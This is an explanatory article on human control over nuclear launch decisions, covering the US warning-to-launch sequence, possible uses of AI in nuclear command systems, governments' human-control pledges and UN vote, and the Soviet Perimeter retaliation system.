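# Human control over nuclear launch decisions and the risk of AI-driven escalation

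## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where AI enters

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Seven of them have said in some form that people will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, armed forces are considering artificial intelligence (AI), and in some places already using it, for work that precedes such a decision, such as detecting a missile launch in satellite data or drawing up the options a leader will choose from.

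Much of the worry about AI in nuclear decisions concerns inadvertent escalation, in which error, misreading or loss of control causes a conflict to grow to a level that no side intended. AI could contribute to this without controlling any weapon, because a false alert or a confident but mistaken assessment could lead a person with full authority to give an order that the facts did not justify. How much protection human control offers therefore depends on where in the process people act, what information they have and how many minutes remain. Most public information about launch procedures concerns the United States, whose officials have described the process in some detail.

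### From warning to launch in the United States

American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). It has to meet two demands, officially called positive and negative control (Hays, *On the Precipice*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Positive control means that the weapons always work when the president orders their use, and negative control means that nobody can ever use them without that order. The two demands conflict when time is short, because an extra check against a mistaken or unauthorised launch could also delay an ordered one.

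The sequence begins with early warning, the detection of missile launches before the warheads land. Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the heat of rocket engines around the globe. Large ground radars, such as the one at Clear Space Force Station in Alaska, track the missiles once they rise above the radar's horizon. Other sensors, most of them on GPS satellites, detect nuclear explosions.

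Warning officers then judge whether North America, or American forces or allies, are under attack, using the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system to collate the sensor data. The assessment draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and radar, an approach the Pentagon calls dual phenomenology. Neither a glint of sunlight that deceives an infrared sensor nor a radar fault will show up on both. Hays suggests, however, that the infrared satellites' indications alone might be enough to wake the president.

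Two military commands share responsibility for this stage. US Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that fuses the data. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which plans and conducts nuclear operations, is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. In written questions to Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, then the nominee to lead STRATCOM, senators asked how he would keep the warning mission from degrading between the two commands (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). Correll promised rigorous oversight of certification, system integration and end-to-end testing. He took over STRATCOM in December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

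If the indications still appear credible, commanders confer over secure links. According to Hays, they first assess the early-warning data. In missile attack conferences, they then coordinate a response as the evidence of a launch grows stronger, and in final conferences they oversee the transmission of orders. The president joins an emergency call on which the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers present their assessment of the possible attack and explain the options.

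Those options come mostly from plans STRATCOM has written in advance. A military aide who stays close to the president reportedly carries a book of these plans in a briefcase called the "football". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the president can pick a prepared plan or, if time permits, ask STRATCOM for an alternative. To give the order, the president proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card called the "biscuit", then transmits the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM.

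STRATCOM passes the order on to the crews who operate land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Hardened satellites and relay aircraft are meant to get the message through even during an attack. The president's codes establish only that the order is genuine, so a crew that follows procedure will carry it out even if the warning behind it was a false alarm.

If the aim is to respond before impact, the whole process has to fit into a missile's flight time. According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that. Hays puts the warning time at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental attacks and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. The Congressional Research Service also cites analysts who estimate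 that the president would have under 10 minutes to take in the warning, review the options and choose one. A 10-minute decision leaves 20 minutes for everyone else's work during a 30-minute flight, but only five during a 15-minute flight. Unless officers skip or hurry steps, the president's time in the shorter case could shrink to almost nothing, so the often repeated 10 minutes is better read as an upper limit.

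### Sole authority and launch on warning

Two features of the American system make those minutes so consequential. The first is sole authority, which allows the president, as commander in chief, to order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, and the senior officers on the call only advise. General Mark Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Officers must follow only legal orders, so in principle they can object to an order they consider illegal. In practice, the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. In answer to a question from the Senate committee, Correll said the president should remain the sole authority.

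Sole authority keeps the decision with an elected civilian and makes it fast. It also makes one person's judgement the human check at the most important point of the sequence, and that person may have trained for the situation far less than the officers who brief him.

The second feature is the option of launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after an attack is detected but before its warheads land. The rationale is that missiles in fixed silos, and above all the command system, are vulnerable to a first strike. A president who waits may have fewer weapons left and less ability to direct them. However, bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea might survive an attack, so some capacity to retaliate would remain after a delay. The time pressure comes from wanting to keep every option available, particularly the silo-based missiles. Correll opposes any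 reduction in their alert level and calls them the most responsive part of the force.

Writers do not use the labels for launch timing consistently. Hays distinguishes three options: launch on tactical warning, which follows unambiguous confirmation of a large attack; launch under attack, which waits for the first detonations; and riding out the attack, which delays any response until the attack is over. The Congressional Research Service uses "launch under attack" for the first of these. Successive U.S. governments have deliberately left unclear which option they would choose, on the theory that an adversary who cannot predict the response will not gamble on a surprise strike.

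Critics of the option to launch promptly on warning of an attack cite the false warnings of the Cold War and argue that, without this option, a president would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president is already free to wait, and that no adviser would mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack under today's conditions. The two sides disagree about how free the president is in practice. A president who is told that the missile silos will be destroyed in eight minutes can legally do nothing, but the briefing makes delay look like a loss.

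Launch procedures differ in other nuclear-armed states. Russia's published 2024 doctrine gives the decision to the president and lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russian territory among the conditions for nuclear use, which allows for launch on warning. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff are thought to have nuclear briefcases like the president's, but outsiders do not know whether he needs either man's cooperation to launch. In Britain the prime minister alone decides, but the country's nuclear force is based entirely on submarines, one of which is always at sea. An attacker is unlikely to find that submarine, so a prime minister has little reason to fire before the facts are clear. In India a political council chaired by the prime minister decides, and the government says it will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. The same false alarm would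 therefore put more pressure to launch quickly on a leader in Moscow than on one in London or Delhi.

### People in, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of human control uses three terms from the debate about autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without any human input.

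A 2012 US Defense Department directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a commentary by ICRAC, which campaigns for robot arms control). According to Human Rights Watch (2013), the directive's "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage targets that an operator has selected, correspond to a human in the loop. Its "human-supervised autonomous" weapons have a human on the loop, and its "autonomous" weapons have the human out of the loop. ICRAC notes that a weapon that can select and attack its own targets counts as autonomous under the directive even if a supervisor can override it. The department kept this definition when it revised the policy in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

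The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), calls for weapons designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate may vary from one weapon to another. Many people, including officers, mistakenly believe that the directive requires the military to keep a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who made this claim in 2021 and says he was wrong.

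The American commitment is stronger for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warning and advice that precede it. But the definitions above suit a single action, such as firing one weapon, and a launch decision is the last of a long chain of actions. Software that discards a satellite reading as noise, or ranks one radar track above another, does so without a person authorising each action. A person can therefore be in the loop for the launch order but not for several earlier steps. Whether that would break the promise depends on which steps count as "critical", which the published wording does not specify.

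### Where AI enters the sequence

The term AI is used loosely, which has caused some apparent contradictions about its place in NC3. It covers programs that follow rules written by people, machine-learning models that find patterns in training data, and generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write analysis, advice and plans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop at which 30 specialists from government, research and philanthropy considered all three types. According to this summary, the United States already uses rule-based AI at several points in its nuclear forces, and the military is probably exploring machine learning. It is unclear whether the military is considering generative AI.

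Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, seems to say the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Different definitions of AI probably explain much of the disagreement. Rule-based software has combined warning data for decades, and someone who has newer learning systems in mind would hardly call that integrating AI. On that reading, American early warning certainly uses older automation, but the public record does not establish that it uses modern AI.

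AI is most established in processing and combining sensor data. The workshop's example of current use is software that merges data from multiple command centres for tactical early warning. Hays describes far more ambitious plans under the Pentagon's programme to connect sensors and forces across the services. Under these plans, AI would assign sensors to track objects, help to tell threats apart and maintain coverage when an enemy jams or destroys parts of the network. Advocates expect earlier detection and fewer false alarms.

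Changes in the warning sensors are creating demand for such software. The Pentagon is moving from a handful of large warning satellites, which a former STRATCOM commander called "big, fat, juicy targets", to many smaller ones in several orbits. Correll also wants to add data from sensors outside the traditional warning system, and told the Senate committee that this would make warnings more accurate. More sources can expose an error in any one of them, but many of the newer ones have not passed the formal certification, required of the established satellites, that they will perform exactly as intended in a nuclear crisis. Hays asks how officers should weigh the lower-quality data. If a fusion program does the weighing for them, they will see a single result and may be unable to tell quickly how much of it came from the weaker sensors.

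The use of AI in the next step, assessing the threat, is so far only under discussion. Workshop participants judged it risky to use programs to predict an adversary's behaviour or estimate what the adversary believes about American intentions. Programs that process satellite data can be trained on many real launches, tests and natural events, but nobody has comparable data on how leaders behave on the brink of nuclear war. A model's predictions about them would therefore rest on theory and loose analogy, and no one could check them in the time available.

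The participants put planning in the higher-risk group for similar reasons. In planning, AI would help write the options that STRATCOM offers the president, using data on geography, forces and likely threats. No public source shows that AI is used this way for nuclear plans. But STRATCOM already adapts its prepared plans as a crisis unfolds, and a tool that could draft a new option in minutes would be appealing when the alternative is a plan written months earlier for different circumstances.

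STRATCOM says it wants AI to speed up the conference and the decision itself while people stay in charge. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep the technology subordinate to human authority. He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that adoption was incomplete. It is uncertain whether quicker analysis would give the president more time. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop expected that it would, while others feared that fast machine analysis would encourage fast choices and speed up the whole conflict.

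AI could also have a less visible role in communications, helping to verify who sent a message and whether anyone has tampered with it, or to keep links working when an enemy is trying to cut them. The satellites that the Space Force intends to use for nuclear communications from the 2030s are designed with room to add AI later. An error here could be grave because crews rely on this channel to learn whether an order is genuine. Congress stated in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise safeguards such as the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle that executing a presidential order requires "positive human actions".

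Specialists worry least about using AI for maintenance. A program that predicts when a component will fail works without time pressure, and a technician can inspect the part to check the prediction. The workshop's members agreed that AI could improve safety here. They also placed early warning among the lower-stakes uses, which may be fair for rule-based software that combines sensor data and has a long service record. But the president's time to decide begins with the warning, and the members themselves saw more risk when they imagined generative models doing the same job.

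The most recent official statements point toward wider use of AI but do not specify where. At STRATCOM's annual symposium in August 2026, Correll listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks, alongside the modernisation of NC3, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*. He has also predicted that the first country to make full and responsible use of AI in "sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control" will gain a profound and possibly existential advantage, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. In the same remarks, he spoke of preserving human judgement and reducing the risk of miscalculation. The functions he listed cover nearly every step of the launch sequence, but he was discussing military power in general, not giving an inventory of nuclear systems.

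The Defense Department classifies its directives for certifying NC3 systems, so outsiders cannot know what standards a machine-learning model would have to meet before warning officers could rely on it. The workshop's participants, some of whom came from government, knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. They also thought that much of the existing equipment was too old to run such systems soon. That leaves time to write the rules first, provided the modernisation programme does not move faster than the rule-making.

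AI can also influence a launch decision from outside NC3, because the officers and officials who advise a president also draw on intelligence and conventional military systems. Shanahan considers these the more likely route. An image-recognition program might flag the movement of mobile missile launchers, or an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on an adversary's mood. Either product could end up in an assessment that reaches the nuclear conference without any indication that AI was used. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. STRATCOM's own aims add to this indirect influence. In October 2024 Cotton praised AI for allowing "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025).

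AI could affect a nuclear launch in two ways. First, a system could order or carry out a launch without a person's authorisation. Officials can prohibit this in a sentence, and Shanahan counts it among the dangers that are well understood and relatively easy to rule out. Second, AI could shape what the decision-maker sees by affecting which signals reach the warning officer, how certain the attack appears, which options are listed and which comes first. Rules about who gives the order don't prevent this second kind of influence. The president would still choose, prove his identity and send a valid order to crews who would turn their keys by hand, but he might be responding to an attack that the software had reported in error.

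## What governments have promised about human control

No treaty obliges a nuclear-armed state to keep people in control of its launch decisions. Governments have instead addressed the issue in national statements, two understandings between American and Chinese presidents, a clause in an American defence act and a UN General Assembly resolution that none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported. Most of the relevant passages are a sentence or two long. They differ in how much of the sequence from warning to launch they cover, so not all of them address the danger that software will misinform a leader who has full control over the decision.

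### The wording of the pledges

In January 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a July 2026 survey of national positions by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. This early official proposal covered only the authorisation of nuclear weapons use.

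Governments began making pledges of their own in 2022. In June, Britain promised in its defence AI strategy to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The second phrase allows for AI in those systems. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in NC3 in 2025, the Ministry of Defence said research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way.

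In August 2022 Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises those three states, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. In the paper, the three governments promised to keep people involved in and in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The Biden administration used nearly the same wording in its Nuclear Posture Review two months later. The wording appears again in the Blueprint for Action, a voluntary text from the 2024 Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the same three governments endorsed.

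Pakistan also endorsed the Blueprint, which is its most direct commitment to human control. In a separate reply to a UN resolution on military AI, it wrote that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", said it supported this principle, and urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. Under the NPT, that term means the five recognised powers, which do not include Pakistan, so Pakistan may have been calling on other states more than committing itself.

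The table below gives the key words of each text as the Arms Control Association quotes them. The last column is an interpretation of those words, since no government has published an official one.

| Text | Central words | Covers warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| US-British-French working paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, for "critical" actions |
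| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | same formula as the working paper | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Section 1638, US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
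| Pakistan's reply to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Unclear |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |
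| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear |

### What turns on "informing"

Suppose a program mistakes a sensor reading for a missile launch and passes a high-confidence result to the warning officers. They brief the president, who orders retaliation. This would not break the promise in the Biden-Xi wording, because a person made the decision to use nuclear weapons. It might breach the 2022 wording, because the program's classification helped inform that decision. A government could still argue that the officers' review provided all the human control it had promised.

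It is also uncertain how long before a nuclear decision an action can count as "informing" it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that states have yet to spell out which critical actions must stay in human hands. Official descriptions of nuclear planning suggest some actions that might qualify. In the United States, STRATCOM and the other combatant commands nominate, vet and select the facilities that nuclear weapons would strike, and the defence secretary approves the plans. A program that ranked those targets would affect the options a president sees months later. Planners would have time to check the ranking, unlike a president with a few minutes to choose.

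India's published command structure raises a similar question. An executive council supplies information to the political council, which decides on nuclear use. In February 2026, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri made a promise to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva about "decisions regarding nuclear weapons". The promise clearly covers the political council's decisions, and the word "regarding" might extend it to decisions on alert levels or targeting. It is unclear whether Misri meant to include software that prepares the executive council's material.

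The meaning of "informing" already matters for American practice. In March 2026 Admiral Correll, the head of STRATCOM, told a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and were helping analyse and interpret vast data streams. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, quotes the statement in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. STRATCOM's mission is wider than nuclear warning, so Correll's statement does not show that AI helps inform launch decisions. If it does, the American pledge requires a human in the loop for that work too.

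Two months after Correll's testimony, the Trump administration restated the pledge in its report to the 2026 NPT review conference. The Arms Control Association treats this as reaffirming existing policy, but the wording changed slightly. The 2022 text required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, while the 2026 text requires one "for informing and executing" them. The new wording could be stricter, because it no longer exempts actions that someone judges not to be critical, or looser, because a single person somewhere in the process might satisfy it.

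China and Russia put more weight on responsibility. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The stated worry is that a machine might act without permission. Guarding against that would not stop a leader from authorising a launch in response to a false alarm. The leader would bear full responsibility, despite having had no means of detecting the error.

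Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human judgement plays a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. Taken literally, the phrase covers warning and planning as well as launch, though people could keep a decisive role even with a great deal of automation around them. Russia also described this approach as "an immutable constant" in the face of technological progress, according to Kimball. The commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, was more conditional in December 2024. In an interview that Su and colleagues translated, he said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the force had not fully studied even the AI it was introducing for routine tasks. That objection would no longer apply once the technology had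 proved itself. The government's later statement contains no such condition and carries more authority than an interview.

### Section 1638 and American law

The American pledge has some support in statute. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the clause on positive human actions, is a statement of "the policy of the United States", which is a weak form of law. Congress wrote "should not compromise" rather than "shall not", and included no ban, spending limit or penalty. Such statements guide officials and give legislators grounds for awkward questions at a hearing, but they do not usually create duties that a court would enforce.

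The clause is also narrow, because positive human actions "in execution of decisions by the President" are only the steps that follow a decision, such as a crew turning its keys. It does not address how the president was informed before deciding. The executive's own promises go further than the law on this point.

In 2023, some members of Congress introduced a stronger measure, a bill to prohibit the use of government funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, as Su and colleagues note. A spending ban is easier to enforce than a declaration of policy, because officials who ignore it are spending money unlawfully. But the bill did not become law, and it too covered only the launch.

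The Arms Control Association's list of American commitments, last reviewed in July 2026, includes no statute later than Section 1638. The list is a short guide and may omit provisions, but Kimball was still calling for new national legislation that month and described "changeable national policies and executive orders" as inadequate. A future president could drop the pledge with a new posture review. So far it has survived one change of administration, from Biden to Trump, which suggests that it does not depend on one party's approach to arms control.

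### The understandings between the United States and China

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting, according to Kimball. The statement matters most as evidence of China's position, because it specifically covers nuclear use, while China's 2025 white paper refers to weapons systems in general.

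Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account to CNBC the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

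Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would surely count as a major military operation. His version therefore covers more kinds of force than the 2024 statement, but it sets a weaker standard for human control. Someone who watches a screen while a system acts is "involved" in the operation without controlling it, and Bessent's first phrase even describes the AI as making the decisions.

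China's published account is different again. Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua presented this as an appeal by Xi rather than an agreement between the two men, and did not mention military decisions. The differences between the accounts would matter less if there were a joint text, but neither AsiaOne nor Xinhua mentions one.

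Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The details might come from the AI dialogue that the two countries agreed to set up in September (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, however, Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). For nuclear weapons, the 2024 statement is therefore still the better evidence of what Beijing and Washington both accept. Its wording is narrower, but the two governments published it and it names the decision to use them.

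### The United Nations vote

States without nuclear weapons are ambivalent about these pledges. In 2023 the United States drafted a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and sought other countries' support for it. The original draft included the promise of human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the final version did not. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear-armed states had questioned the principle, saying in closed meetings that a promise to keep humans in control might legitimize human decisions to use the weapons.

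Two years later Mexico and other states proposed a text that dealt with this worry directly. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The Assembly demanded that, "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". In a statement to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, Zimbabwe said it voted in favour "not as a license for any use or threat of use" of the weapons (Zimbabwe, 2025).

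The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind member states, so the opponents were refusing to endorse a political demand.

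Four of them opposed something close to their own stated policy. Britain, France and the United States had promised human control in 2022, and Russia told the NPT conference much the same a few months after the vote. They have offered little public explanation. American diplomats rejected a companion resolution on military AI because, they said, it risked starting down "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That argument would also apply to the nuclear resolution. Japan, which abstained, cited the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

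The resolution differs from the national pledges in three ways that probably also cost it votes. It covers the whole command system, whereas most pledges cover only decisions or the actions that support them. It asks governments to publish how they put human control into practice in some of their most secret systems. It also ties human control to disarmament, which the recognised nuclear powers resist. At the 2026 NPT conference, according to Kimball, they had every passage removed that would have committed them to begin negotiations. The language that reassured Zimbabwe may therefore have helped to put off Britain and France. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), the RSIS analysis of the vote, calls the nuclear powers' reaction unsurprising. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious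 step that rivalry and uneven commitments will limit.

The vote is among the few official indications of where Israel and North Korea stand. In October 2025 Su and colleagues listed both, along with Russia and India, as having no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, though Russia and India have since made statements on the subject. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about who controls them would amount to admitting that it does. North Korean law provides for automatic nuclear retaliation in some circumstances, so a pledge of human control would be hard to reconcile with the country's doctrine.

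The nuclear-armed states have taken no joint step since then that fills the gap. Russia and the United States had submitted their pledges to the 2026 NPT conference, which was the third in a row to end without a consensus document. Kimball adds that informal UN exchanges on AI in targeting and military decision-making were inconclusive, and that the REAIM process lacks American, Russian and Chinese support.

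### The dispute over definitions

Russia has objected more openly than any other nuclear power to the terms used in this debate. In a December 2024 submission to the UN, it called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements. It also opposed "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and requirements that systems be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia objected on the grounds that none of these terms has a clear definition in international law. The submission was about military AI in general, but proposals about nuclear weapons use the same terms.

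This is legally reasonable, because if a treaty banned weapons without "meaningful" human control, each party would decide for itself what was meaningful and could excuse its own systems while condemning a rival's. Other governments have not settled what the term means. In UN discussions of autonomous weapons, Britain said that the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon, the environment and the context of use. The United States largely avoids the word "control" and speaks of machines that help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Pakistan applied the phrase "meaningful human control" to nuclear weapons without defining it.

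The usual reply is that nobody can test an undefined pledge. Su and colleagues point out that one country may take human control to mean a human in the loop, while another takes it to mean a human on the loop. Both could report that they had kept their promise, even if the second country's system could launch without anyone's authorisation. Russia's position is also somewhat circular. It has argued that talks on rules for AI are premature because states lack a common understanding, yet talks are the usual way to reach one. The "decisive role" that Russia promises for human judgement has no legal definition either.

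The pledges have some value, because a government that has publicly promised to leave the decision to a person would suffer politically if it were found to have built a system that launches by itself. Critics who call them nearly worthless therefore go a little too far. Two analysts whom Su and colleagues quote, Saltini and Pan, say that without benchmarks and rules the pledges provide "little more than an illusion of safety". This criticism is much stronger for warning and advice, where an official can describe almost any arrangement as human control so long as a person sees the result.

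The talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, have produced some of the missing detail. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that people keep significant control over a weapon's critical functions, by which it meant selecting and attacking targets. A 2024 UN report on states' views lists more specific requirements: operators need enough information about the system's capabilities and the situation, and must be able to exercise judgement, limit the system's tasks and targets and the duration, area and scale of its use, change its objectives, and interrupt or deactivate it.

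Only part of this applies to nuclear launch decisions. A warning officer needs to know what a detection program can and cannot recognise, and must be free to reject its result. Limits on area or duration make little sense for a system that must monitor the whole globe continuously. The power to interrupt is useful before a launch order but of very little use afterwards, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

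Su and colleagues therefore suggest discussing human control in nuclear settings separately from the autonomous weapons talks, one function at a time. For early warning, states might agree that an officer must be able to see which sensors support an alert and overrule the program that issued it. Russia would have little basis for objecting that this requirement is too vague for an agreement, but it might well refuse to discuss how its warning system works.

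## Automated retaliation and the incentive to remove people

A human-in-the-loop rule most clearly forbids a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself when its sensors detect certain conditions. The Soviet Union came close to building one in the 1980s. A government might want such a system because an enemy's first strike could kill the only people authorized to order retaliation. It might also hope that an adversary would take a threat more seriously if nobody could call it off at the last moment.

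### Fear of losing the leadership

A decapitation strike kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. According to Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, both superpowers' command systems were so fragile during the Cold War that neither side could safely wait until after an attack to retaliate (Blair, 2014). Giving one person sole authority to launch makes the problem worse, because an enemy may only have to kill or isolate that person to prevent a lawful launch order.

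One remedy is pre-delegation, in which a leader gives lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Blair (1993) reports in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national authorities and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. Versions of this arrangement existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed they were still in effect in 1993. Pre-delegation leaves the decision to people, but it increases the number who could start a nuclear war by mistake or without permission, so a leader who distrusts his generals may prefer to rely on a machine.

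### How the Soviet Perimeter system worked

Soviet commanders strongly feared decapitation and had very little time to respond. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, who was responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told American interviewers in 1992 that he had firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a collection prepared for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Soviet forces considered an attack confirmed only when radar had established the missiles' course, about 14 minutes before the first impact. Korobushin thought this was ample even if the leaders took ten minutes to decide, since the order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. By those figures, the margin was under three minutes, even for missiles coming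 all the way from the United States.

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, was a backup in case an attack destroyed the normal chain of command. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it, described how it worked. A senior official first had to switch the system on, which was supposed to happen only in a crisis. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then had to indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they did, the system checked its links to the General Staff's war room. If the links still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for a while, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, on the assumption that surviving leaders could give orders. If the links were dead, launch authority passed to the people on duty in a protected bunker.

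The remaining steps required almost no people. According to Blair, the message that switched the system on contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles. With those codes, the bunker's radio station could send a launch order to communications rockets up to 600 miles away. During a flight of about 30 minutes, these rockets would pass over the missile fields and transmit firing orders directly to the nuclear missiles, bypassing the local crews. American intelligence tracked a test on 13 November 1984 in which a communications rocket from southern Russia relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

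People therefore acted at two points, when they switched the system on and when the bunker crew responded. Accounts differ on how much the crew could decide. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", which sounds like a formality, whereas later accounts describe duty officers who would choose whether to launch. Even officers with a real choice would have had little information. They would have seen an explosion on their instruments and lost contact with Moscow, with no one to ask whether an accident had caused both.

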